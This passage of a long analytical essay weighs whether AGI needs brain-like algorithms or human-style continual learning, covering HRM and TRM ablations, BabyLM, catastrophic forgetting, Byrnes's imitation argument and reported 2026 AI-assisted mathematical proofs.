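Byrnes replied that people born blind, and deafblind people, are basically as smart and competent as anyone else, except at things that depend directly on the missing sense. They wouldn't be if human intelligence came from seeing huge numbers of images. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than the 200 million tokens he estimates for a typical person by adulthood. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, however, says that deaf and blind people do much worse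 at language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Deafblind people are a complicated example because they vary a great deal. McGill University describes deafblindness as an umbrella of conditions. Many deafblind people have some sight or hearing, or had both when they were young. Helen Keller, for example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. People who are completely blind from birth are better evidence, though only about vision.

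The argument also depends on how much information the other senses carry. Byrnes, going from memory, thinks more than 99 percent of sensory data is visual and more than 99.5 percent is either visual or auditory. On those figures, a child with no sight or hearing would get at most about 10¹³ bits by the age of 12, roughly a thirteenth of the information in the text collection. Knoche guesses that adding the other senses might double the visual total. If so, a blind child would still get more information than the model.

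So intelligence doesn't require abundant images. But even if Byrnes is right about the senses, a deafblind child still gets about a thirteenth as much raw information as a model. The 100,000-fold gap is in words, and a child's other experience may help make up for having so few.

Children can also choose what to learn about. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that in theory this could explain the entire gap, because the answer to a well-chosen question can be as informative as thousands of random facts. According to the paper, this probably doesn't happen in practice, since the things children choose to explore don't seem especially informative.

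### Eighteen simulated years

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's thirty hours of driving lessons with self-driving systems' billions of miles, because the teenager also has years of other experience. But he argues that giving a machine those years would not make up the difference. Suppose a general learning program spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, and then practiced for thirty hours in a real car. Byrnes says that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, somebody would already have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

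Knoche answered that the resulting network might be too big to fit in a car. Tesla's current on-board computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at most, and the brain has more than a thousand times that many synapses. A network that small may never drive as well as a person, however many miles it trains on. Both companies also train their software inside learned simulators, so a lack of imagined practice can't be holding them back.

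Knoche gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few standard improvements and about two years of varied driving experience, could drive as well as a human. Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours. That is almost 600 times as long as the teenager's lessons, but less than a fifth of the waking experience an 18-year-old has had.

Memory explains why such a system isn't in cars, but not why nobody has built one in a data centre. A carmaker has little reason to train a driver it can't sell, but an AI company would have a very good reason to, because a program that could learn to drive this way could presumably learn many other jobs too. Knoche concedes that a few ideas are still missing, especially for building a model of the world that a machine can keep using and updating as it learns. He expects these ideas to look much like existing methods,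 while Byrnes expects them to be quite different.

### Language models with a child's supply of words

The BabyLM challenge makes the comparison between children and language models fairer by limiting the models' training data to 100 million words. Entrants can use any training method, and the organisers test the models on grammar, understanding of short texts and how well they generalise.

In the first round, which Warstadt and colleagues ran in 2023, the best entries outscored models that had trained on trillions of words. These entries used a redesigned version of BERT, an older type of transformer that learns by filling in missing words. Many other entrants trained their models on easy text first and then on harder text, roughly as parents and schools teach children, but this rarely helped much.

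In 2024, entrants could also train models on images paired with text. None of these models beat the organisers' baselines, so adding images didn't help in the way that Cannell's explanation would suggest. Entries that used more computation tended to do better, which fits Knoche's view that machines can make up for a shortage of data with more computation. The winning model in 2023 went through its text hundreds of times, while a child hears most sentences once. Since 2025, the rules have allowed at most ten passes.

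These results are good evidence that learning grammar from the number of words a child encounters doesn't require a brain-like algorithm. They are much weaker evidence about a 12-year-old's other abilities, such as explaining a joke, planning a birthday party or making a case for a later bedtime, because the BabyLM tests cover hardly any of them.

### An experiment that could separate knowledge from algorithm

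Researchers could settle more of this question by extending the disguised video game experiment. People and programs would each play both the ordinary version and the one with no visual cues. Some programs would start with no knowledge, and others would first learn from thousands of other games and videos so that, like people, they would expect a key to open a door. The researchers would count every program's imagined moves as well as its real ones.

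If people learn faster only because of what they know, the experienced programs should match them on the ordinary version, and the inexperienced ones should come close on the disguised version. If people still needed only a hundredth as many moves on the disguised version, they would probably have a better algorithm or a bigger network. Testing programs of several sizes would help show which. People would still know about gravity and arrow keys, so the researchers would have to scramble those too. Dubey and colleagues tried a version like that and found it extremely hard, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

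In 2018 the researchers couldn't compare people with programs on the full game, because it was too hard for the programs of the time. They had designed it to resemble *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which players must explore for a long time before scoring. The program Agent57 has since beaten the human benchmark on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the comparison may now be possible.

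## What happens when brain-inspired parts are tested

The disguised game would compare whole learners, so it couldn't show which of the brain's features help people learn fast. To test a single feature, researchers can build it into a program, measure how well the program does, then remove it and measure again. Engineers call this an ablation. If the program gets worse, the feature was useful in that program, but something else might have worked just as well. Removing the carburettor from an old car would stop it running, even though cars can be built with fuel injection instead.

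### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released a small puzzle-solving network called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases the network's design on three ideas from neuroscience. The brain processes information in stages, with higher areas handling more abstract matters. The stages work at different speeds, which neuroscientists link to slow brain waves of 4 to 8 cycles a second and fast ones of 30 to 100. Feedback connections let the brain go over the same material several times and refine it.

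HRM therefore has two modules, both small transformers. The fast one works out details at every step. The slow one, which its designers meant for planning, updates once every T steps:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) at every T-th step

Here x is the puzzle, f_L and f_H are the fast and slow modules, and z_L and z_H are the lists of numbers that store their intermediate results. T was 2 in the main experiments, so the slow module ran half as often as the fast one.

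The main test was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM has 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 puzzles, with many altered copies of each. It solved 40.3 percent of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5 percent for o3-mini-high, a much larger language model from OpenAI. It solved 5 percent of the harder ARC-AGI-2.

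An ordinary transformer of HRM's size solved only 21 percent of ARC-AGI-1, but it lacked both HRM's brain-like hierarchy and its outer loop, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the hierarchy contributed. The outer loop could run HRM's two modules up to 16 times on a puzzle, with each pass continuing from the last. During training, HRM got a correction after every pass.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested the contribution of HRM's two modules separately from that of its outer loop in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation then replaced the two modules with a transformer of the same size and kept the outer loop. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, and the two did equally well with a single pass through the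 loop. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

The outer loop mattered far more. Allowing a second pass added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher even when it had only one pass to answer.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and gave the fast one twice as many layers to keep the model the same size. This version did as well as the original or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

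Wang and colleagues also justified the outer loop by analogy with the brain, citing evidence that brain rhythms control when learning happens and that people switch between quick and deliberate thought. Defenders of the analogy could therefore count the loop as a brain-inspired part, but ARC Prize noted that the earlier Universal Transformer already had one. Several of HRM's parts came from ideas in neuroscience, and only the ablations showed which of them contributed to its performance.

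The scores are also weaker evidence of general reasoning than they seem. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives the new grid and an identity number for the puzzle but not the worked examples, so it must have learned the rule for that number in training. When ARC Prize trained it only on examples from the 400 puzzles in the test, leaving out 560 others, it still solved 31 percent. Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM could fail even a puzzle with one unknown cell.

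### A smaller model without the neuroscience

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, thought the biological arguments made it hard to tell why HRM worked. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The paper interprets the slow state as the model's current answer and the fast state as its working notes. With 7 million parameters, TRM solved 44.6 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 percent of ARC-AGI-2, beating HRM on both.

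HRM and TRM are closer in size than the usual parameter counts suggest. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* that these counts leave out about 449 million parameters in a table with entries for individual puzzles. With the table, HRM has 476 million parameters and TRM has 456 million. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's accuracy falls to zero without the puzzle's correct identity number, so the model depends completely on the table.

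Jolicoeur-Martineau tested TRM's parts on very hard Sudokus. The full model solved 87.4 percent of them, and using separate fast and slow networks lowered this to 82.4 percent. The biggest drop, to 56.5 percent, came from restoring HRM's training shortcut, which sends corrections back through only the last step of each module. Wang and colleagues had defended the shortcut as closer to what a brain could do, since neurons probably can't store a full record of their past activity.

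When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged the answer and the working notes into a single state, the score fell to 71.9 percent. This result favoured the original design, since it could have meant that separate fast and slow states were necessary.

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) removes the second state. Its model has one state of 512 channels, and each channel blends new results into old ones at its own rate. The fastest channels keep only the latest result, while the slowest average over dozens of steps. Without averaging, the model solved 99 percent of its training Sudokus but only 55 percent of new ones. Averaging at one shared rate raised the share of new Sudokus solved to 82 percent, and letting the rates differ across channels raised it to 91 percent.

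So working at several speeds, one of the three ideas from neuroscience, did help, though the separate modules weren't necessary. Glass and colleagues think slow channels help by making it harder to memorise the training puzzles. If so, the benefit may shrink for models that train on trillions of tokens and see most of them only once.

The value of separate modules also depends on the task. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate modules with the same total number of parameters. Sharing was better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate modules were slightly better on Sudoku and a simulation called the Game of Life, and the two performed almost equally on arithmetic. The paper's best model shares one module and gains most from careful training.

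| Model | Parameters, without the puzzle table | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Glass and colleagues | 7 million | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 13.6 million | 59.5% | 11.7% |

An ablation can also be inconclusive. Neri and colleagues added another level of nested loops to HRM, TRM and a related model and found no consistent benefit. But they had only one GPU, and every version solved almost no puzzles, so the test would have missed a real benefit.

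In May 2026 Sapient Intelligence (2026) announced HRM-Text, which applies the company's hierarchy to language. The model has a billion parameters and scored 60.7 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on 40 billion tokens, which is very little data for such a score. However, the company also replaced raw web text with questions and answers and changed what the model trains to predict (The Indian Express, *What is HRM-Text, a new frontier-level AI model built from scratch*, 2026). Someone would have to train an ordinary transformer in the same way to find out how much the hierarchy contributed.

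### Two features that did transfer

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that neurons in a cat's visual cortex each respond to a small patch of the scene, called its receptive field. Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, copy this arrangement. In 1989 Yann LeCun tested it on a tiny set of handwritten digits, 320 for training and 160 for testing. A network whose units took input from the whole image got 87 percent right. Limiting each unit to a small patch raised the score to 88.5 percent and cut the number of connections by more than half.

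LeCun then made units in different places use the same connection strengths, so that once the network learned to detect a stroke in one corner, it could detect it everywhere. This raised the score to 94 percent, and doing it in a second layer raised it to 98.4 percent. A brain can't do this because a synapse has no way to copy its strength to another synapse across the cortex, so the visual cortex has to develop similar detectors separately in each place. Local receptive fields came from neuroscience, but most of the improvement in this test came from sharing connection strengths.

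Local receptive fields are also replaceable. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into squares and fed them to a transformer, which can relate any square to any other from the first layer. It did worse than similar convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million images, and better than the best of them after training on 300 million. The brain's local arrangement reduces the amount of training data needed, which matters more for animals because they can't look at 300 million labelled photographs.

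Experience replay is the other well-known example. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games, stored its recent experience and learned from random samples of it. Without replay, a program learns from long runs of almost identical frames and tends to forget what it learned earlier. When Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues removed replay in a 2015 experiment, the score in *Breakout* fell from 317 to 10, and scores in the other four games they tested fell by more than half.

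DeepMind called replay biologically inspired because rats reactivate memories of a maze while they sleep. But Long-Ji Lin had proposed the method for machines in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known evidence from sleeping rats. Replay in rats often covers whole routes in order and at high speed, while DQN picked single moments at random.

In 2016 Mnih and colleagues replaced replay with many copies of the program playing at the same time. Their combined experience was varied enough to train on without a store of old frames. A rat can't use this method because it has only one body. HRM contains a small learner of DQN's type that decides when to stop working on a puzzle, and Wang and colleagues report that this learner trains stably without replay.

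### Starting from engineering, or from spikes

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google designed the transformer in 2017 without a model of the brain. They argued that it suited GPUs because it took in all the words at once, and that information had only a short path to travel between distant words. It soon beat the best translation systems. Despite its psychological name, "attention" in a transformer is a weighted average whose weights depend on how well pairs of tokens match. The layout of the most successful AI design so far therefore came from what suited the hardware, although its adjustable connections came from neuroscience.

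Other researchers have tried to make language models more like brains. In September 2025 Pan and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, whose units communicate in counts of spikes. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer made by Alibaba, replaced its attention with versions that need less computation, and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. The smaller of their two models kept about 90 percent of Qwen's performance on general tests. With an input of four million tokens, it began answering more than 100 times sooner than Qwen.

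That impressive speed came from attention that needs less computation, which doesn't depend on spikes. The spikes should save energy on chips designed for them, but the experiment used ordinary GPUs, which could only simulate them. SpikingBrain also got most of its knowledge from Qwen, so the comparison shows that a language model can be converted to spikes with some loss of ability, but not that a spiking network would learn as well if trained from scratch.

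### Birds without a layered cortex

Animals that lack a feature of the human brain offer a kind of natural ablation. Crows, for example, have no six-layered cortex, and the matching part of their brain, the pallium, consists mostly of clusters of neurons. In 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues gave eight New Caledonian crows pieces that were each too short to reach food. Four worked out how to join two pieces into a longer tool, and one went on to make tools from three and four pieces.

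Crows manage this with small brains densely packed with neurons. In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 1.2 billion neurons in a raven's pallium. A capuchin monkey has about as many in its cortex, but its whole brain weighs nearly four times as much as a raven's.

So six layers aren't necessary for making tools or solving new problems at a crow's level. Birds may still share a circuit layout with mammals, though. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues traced nerve fibres in pigeons and owls and found that the sensory parts of the pallium have circuits arranged much like those of the cortex, with fibres crossing at right angles. In 2025 Fernando García-Moreno's group found that similar sensory circuits in birds and mammals grow from different cells and at different stages of development, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately.

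Byrnes can accept all of this, because a bird's pallium might run the cortex's algorithm without the layers. If evolution reached that algorithm twice, it may be an especially good one, at least for animals with brains made of neurons. But the comparison can't show whether layers help with abilities that people have and crows lack, such as algebra, because crows and people also differ in many other ways.

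Differences within one species are easier to interpret. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum, which normally contains most of the brain's neurons. She had been late to walk and talk, and her movements and speech were still somewhat impaired, but she had married and had a child. Other parts of her brain had probably taken over some of the cerebellum's functions. Even so, her case casts doubt on forecasts that assume AGI must match every neuron in the brain.

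### When networks resemble brains

Some people think AI has already converged on the brain's methods, partly because networks trained on photographs develop edge detectors like those in the visual cortex and can predict its activity. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared many networks and found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the activity of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys, though nobody had trained the networks to predict it.

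In this type of study, researchers show the same images to an animal and a network, then look for a weighted sum of the network's units that reproduces each neuron's response. They test that sum on images they held back. Because the sum can draw on thousands of units, a good fit shows that the network contains information similar to what the neuron carries, but not that the two compute it in the same way.

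In 2024, Colin Conwell and colleagues compared more than 200 vision models with scans of people's brains. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity about equally well, and a network's training images mattered more than its architecture. Because both designs score about the same, a high score is poor evidence that the brain shares either one.

Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that some impressive results in language studies depended on how researchers had split the data. Brain recordings made close together in time tend to look alike. When researchers put neighbouring recordings in both the fitting set and the test set, a trivial predictor that used only which recordings were close together predicted the test recordings better than the language models did.

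The evidence for a real similarity is better in vision. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images meant to make chosen neurons in a monkey fire especially strongly. Many of the images drove those neurons harder than any natural photograph the researchers had tried. A network that can do this has captured much of how the neurons respond, but a different learning rule could have produced the same responses.

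HRM shows how misleading resemblance can be. Wang and colleagues measured how many independent directions each module's activity used, with a formula called the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. PR is 10 if activity varies equally in ten directions and 1 if it varies in only one. HRM's slow module scored 90 and its fast one 30, a ratio of about 3, compared with about 2.25 between high and low areas of the mouse cortex. Before training, the two modules had scored almost the same, so the match came from learning. Wang and colleagues suggested that it might help explain the model's success, but stressed that the evidence was only correlational. However, a same-size transformer did nearly as well in the same training loop, and removing the slow module did no harm.

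The similar performance of different AI designs is a separate argument for convergence. A reader of Byrnes's essay listed several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, that perform about as well but not much better. The reader inferred that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale, so the brain's design probably isn't special either. Another reader replied that the bottleneck might come from the approach these models share. They all learn by backpropagation and mostly by predicting text, so their similar performance can't show how well a different kind of learner would do.

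Designs with similar average scores can still differ in a feature that matters a great deal for one job. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on the same data. Pure Mamba models matched transformers on many tasks but were worse at copying from their input, for example when looking up a number in a long phone book. A model combining the two designs beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

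### What would show that a feature is necessary

Ablations cannot show that a feature is necessary, because someone may always find a replacement. The most convincing arguments that AGI needs a feature start from what the task requires. "Hierarchical Reasoning Model" gives an argument of this kind. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. Under standard assumptions in computer science, some problems need more steps as they get bigger, so no fixed number is enough for every size.

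A machine that solves such problems therefore has to repeat some of its computation. This fits the finding that HRM's outer loop mattered more than its hierarchy. But the repetition could take other forms, since a language model that reasons in text already runs again for every token.

| Evidence | What it can show about a feature |
|---|---|
| The program does worse without it, at the same size and with the same data and computing | It is useful in that program |
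| Another part does the same job as well | It is replaceable for that job |
| A system that has it succeeds | It is sufficient together with the rest of that system |
| An animal or machine without it succeeds | It isn't necessary for that ability |
| A network's activity resembles the brain's | None of these, though it may suggest what to test |
| The task can't be done without it, whatever the design | It is necessary for that task |

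## Whether AGI must keep learning as people do

Continual learning, meaning lasting learning from new experience during use, is the human ability that researchers most often say AI lacks. Its absence is a reason to expect AGI late only if it meets Kokotajlo's two conditions, that AGI probably needs continual learning and that engineers won't manage to add it fairly soon.

### What a language model keeps

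If a bookkeeper tells a new colleague that one supplier always bills a month late, the colleague may remember this for years. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, explains that the hippocampus stores a new memory quickly, in a group of neurons that overlaps little with others. The cortex then absorbs the memory more gradually.

If the bookkeeper tells an LLM instead, the model's weights (its parameters) stay the same, because developers freeze them before release. The remark goes into the context window, the text that the model can take in at once. At the start of 2026, the largest windows held one to two million tokens. When the conversation ends, the remark is lost unless the software saved a note for the model to reread. The developer may train the model further, but usually months later and for all customers at once.

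A note works well for recording a supplier's billing habits, but it is a poor substitute for what a bookkeeper gains from five years of reading invoices, such as a sense for when one looks wrong.

### Why networks forget

Developers can't simply leave training switched on, because a network that trains on a new task tends to lose its old skills. A toy network with two weights shows how this happens. Its output is

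w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A is to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and the network has learned to do this with both weights at 1. Task B is to output 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The second weight has no effect on task B, so training on B raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now gets B right but outputs 4 on task A. The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 solve both tasks, and the network would learn them if training alternated between A and B instead of using B alone.

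Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when it happens in a real network. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three types of remedy. Developers can mix old examples in with the new ones, slow down changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or add new weights for new skills. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular version of the third, trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. It takes little compute but works poorly for large changes in skill.

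Forgetting may be less of an obstacle than it once seemed. Developers train LLMs in several stages on very different data, and Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that this wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Bigger networks have more room to keep tasks apart, so training on one disturbs the others less. But Transformer mentions some evidence that larger LLMs forget more, and developers also take precautions such as mixing in old data, so size alone doesn't explain why staged training works. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though he has co-founded a company that depends on curing it.

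Infinite Faculty describes a bigger gap in how well learning builds on itself. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterwards. LLMs have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they learn an entirely new field less efficiently than one would expect from that experience.

### The argument from on-the-job learning

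In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that researchers wouldn't solve it within the next few years. He argued that employees are valuable mainly because they improve. A new hire may be little use for months, but she notices her mistakes and learns how the office works. Patel compared working with an LLM to teaching the saxophone by giving each pupil one attempt, then sending him away and writing notes on his mistakes for the next beginner. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

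The comparison is fair for skills that people can't put into words, but less so for office work, because much of that work already consists of following written instructions and an LLM starts out knowing far more than a new hire. Patel gives good reasons to think continual learning would make AI much more useful. To show that AGI needs it, he would also have to show that notes and retraining can't replace it.

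### Whether a machine can learn to learn by imitation

Byrnes tried to fill part of that gap in 2026. An LLM begins by imitating human writing, so one might hope that it would pick up people's way of learning too. Byrnes argues that it can't:

1. A real continual learner has a rule for permanently changing its weights, and can use that rule to go from knowing nothing to being an expert. DQN, the Atari-playing program, is an example.
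2. Suppose a transformer watches DQN practise *Breakout* for a million steps, from random moves to skilled play, and learns to predict each move. Its developers then freeze its weights.
3. To keep improving as DQN would, the frozen transformer would have to reproduce, using only temporary activity, what DQN does by changing its weights over millions of steps.
4. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and would eventually find DQN's learning rule. A real transformer can find only the closest match among the things a transformer can compute, and Byrnes thinks the closest match is a poor one.
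5. The only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is therefore to run the learning algorithm. A developer who does that is no longer relying on imitation.

By the same reasoning, an LLM could imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a known branch of mathematics, but it couldn't imitate the years he might spend building a field that nobody has written about.

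Byrnes told readers not to take this narrow point as an argument that LLMs are stupid or can't grow into superintelligence. He doubts that developers could give an LLM a separate learning algorithm, but he left the question open. One reader objected that the latest models learn by reinforcement as well as imitation, and Byrnes admitted he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between different claims.

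Much of the discussion in the comments was about a thought experiment in which developers train an LLM on text without linear algebra or anything that builds on it, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices, and a transformer's fixed number of layers lets it build only a few new ideas on top of each other in one pass. It can write itself notes, but it reads them with the same weights, so Byrnes thinks they would help no more than extra pages in a textbook it can't follow.

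One reader replied that writing removes the limit. A model could reach a small insight in its last layers, put it in simple words and start the next pass from there, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations it can easily use. He agreed that current models would fail the test and thought better learning algorithms might be needed, but he thought it plausible that larger models would pass.

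Byrnes predicts that an LLM relying on notes, without changing its weights, would never do the task well enough in practice, though he accepts that it could in principle carry out any computation by writing out the steps. Carrying out the thought experiment could test this prediction. It would be expensive because someone would have to train a large model from scratch, but developers already filter their training data for other reasons.

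Byrnes also suggested an easier test, which is to train a transformer on records of a program's practice, cut off before the program stops improving, and see whether the transformer goes on to beat anything it was shown. He was responding to another reader, who had cited an experiment in which a transformer trained on such records seemed to outplay the program. Byrnes answered that the transformer had probably seen later records in which the program played better, and the reader agreed that he had misread the graph. A third reader reported a small success of roughly the kind Byrnes had in mind. A recurrent network trained on 50-step records of a program working out which of several gambles pays best, and it kept learning usefully until step 100. But that task needs little more than running averages, so the result is weak evidence about learning a new science.

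### Getting by with notes and retraining

Some people expect the existing workarounds to be enough. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, thinks that if companies keep scaling up their systems, they will get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it".

Infinite Faculty describes how a model might combine note-taking with further training. The model writes notes on its work, draws further conclusions from them, and looks them up when they are relevant. Its developers then train it to give the same answers without the notes, which moves the knowledge into its weights. Cost and technical difficulty have often kept developers from combining these steps, and both should fall as smaller models become more capable. In February 2026, Sakana AI published a faster method, in which a second network reads a document and directly produces a set of LoRA weights.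 Byrnes liked the idea but didn't count it as real continual learning, because he doubts that such methods can build up wholly new ways of thinking.

Companies also release new models every few months, and each can be trained to avoid the last one's failures. One of Byrnes's readers suggested treating the whole line of models as the learner. This works for mistakes that many customers report, but it doesn't help the bookkeeper, because no one training a model for general use is interested in the bookkeeper's supplier.

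A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that the obstacle was now more economic than technical. If a model learned on the job, every firm would need its own copy of the weights and would have to start again whenever it upgraded. Another reader pointed out that lasting learning is of little use if it is slow. An assistant that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person picks up in 5 or 10. So an employer would also want sample efficiency, which solving catastrophic forgetting wouldn't provide.

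### The predictions for 2026

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

The method that attracted the most attention was Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025. Some of its layers adapt to new information at once, while others change slowly to protect old knowledge. Google's test model, Hope, beat ordinary transformers on several language benchmarks and was good at finding details in long texts. But it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Google didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". The paper's lead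 author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that it was enough.

Google took the idea of having Hope's layers change at different rates partly from brain waves. Sapient Intelligence did the same for HRM, but most of HRM's benefit came from another part of its design. To know whether the different rates improve Hope's benchmark scores, someone would also have to test a version in which every layer changes at the same rate.

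With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong by Liu's standard, which requires a system to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it faces, and add what it learns without overwriting what it already knows. The best-documented AI project of the year still relied on prompts, messages and a separately trained model. Amodei's statement was too vague to be proved wrong. It may be right, since a problem can be easier than it seems and still take more than a year to solve.

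Slow progress in products is also poor evidence that continual learning is hard to build, because a company might know how to do it and choose not to sell it. Gabe Goodhart of IBM notes that businesses trust a model partly because its behavior stays the same from day to day. If a model kept changing, the safety tests its developer ran before release might no longer apply, and malicious users could teach it to be racist.

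### How long a new idea might take

Scott Alexander addresses the second condition in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He grants, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs an idea as big as the transformer, and asks how long people should expect to wait for it. He doesn't discuss continual learning by name.

His answer uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that the wait ends within the next f years is

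f / (t + f)

Transformers were nine years old when Alexander wrote, which gives an even chance of a comparable idea within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. If AGI needs something as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25 percent chance of it within about five years. He adds that companies could scale up a new idea quickly because they already own the chips.

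This estimate uses no information about AI except two dates, and the next big idea might not be the one that gives machines lasting learning. But Alexander needs only a rough figure, because he is answering people who think a missing idea puts AGI too far off to worry about. They would have to explain why this wait should be so much longer than earlier ones. He also argues that AI companies have little reason to look for a replacement for LLMs while bigger ones keep getting better, and that they will start trying the alternatives they already have if LLMs stop improving. One reader who had found Byrnes's imitation argument convincing said this changed his mind about how reassuring that argument was.

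### Two proofs by machines that don't learn on the job

In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the method in unusual detail. About 10,000 agents worked at the same time and could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 other agents had just solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI put that solution in the new agents' prompts. It also used Codex, its coding tool, to combine the most useful ideas from different groups and pass them on.

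The agents found the proof after 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens of output. That much text would fill a two-million-token context window 65,000 times. No agent could have held more than a small fraction of the work in its context at once, so the project depended on messages and summaries.

The weights also changed once. OpenAI was still training the model when the project began, and partway through it switched the agents to a further trained version. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that this training used the agents' own progress, so the switch was closer to replacing staff with better-educated staff than to learning on the job. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gave most of the credit to the power of the model and less than 10 percent to having many agents.

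The result is strong evidence that a machine can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics without learning as people do. A human mathematician would have needed years of study first. The model was trained in advance, and for the remaining 88 hours it could rely on notes instead of further training.

The Riemann hypothesis is a less clear case. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with an internal version of Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that they worked on it for about six weeks, with Alpöge choosing which directions to explore and Claude developing the arguments. Alpöge said that Claude had far outpaced him by the end. It is unclear how Claude kept track of six weeks of work, or whether Anthropic retrained it along the way. Even if its weights never changed, Alpöge could keep learning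 throughout the project and remember what had failed in earlier weeks.

Byrnes could reply that neither proof required a new field. He thinks LLMs are very good at combining concepts from their training data but bad at inventing concepts and then building on them. The Riemann proof may eventually test this view, but it runs to about 17 million lines of computer code, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody fully understands it yet. Mathematicians are trying to write shorter explanations of it. Byrnes's view will be hard to defend if they find that the proof rests on new ideas as fruitful as the matrix once was, but not if they find an immense, ingenious use of known ideas.

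### Measuring improvement on the job

Both proofs answered questions that mathematicians had stated exactly, and a computer could check the answers. Office work would test Patel's argument more directly, because doing it well often depends on what colleagues expect.

Patel's argument implies that no AI model would do a firm's work as well as the firm's own staff, because the staff have spent months or years learning what their colleagues consider a good chart or an important finding, and a model starts every task without that knowledge.

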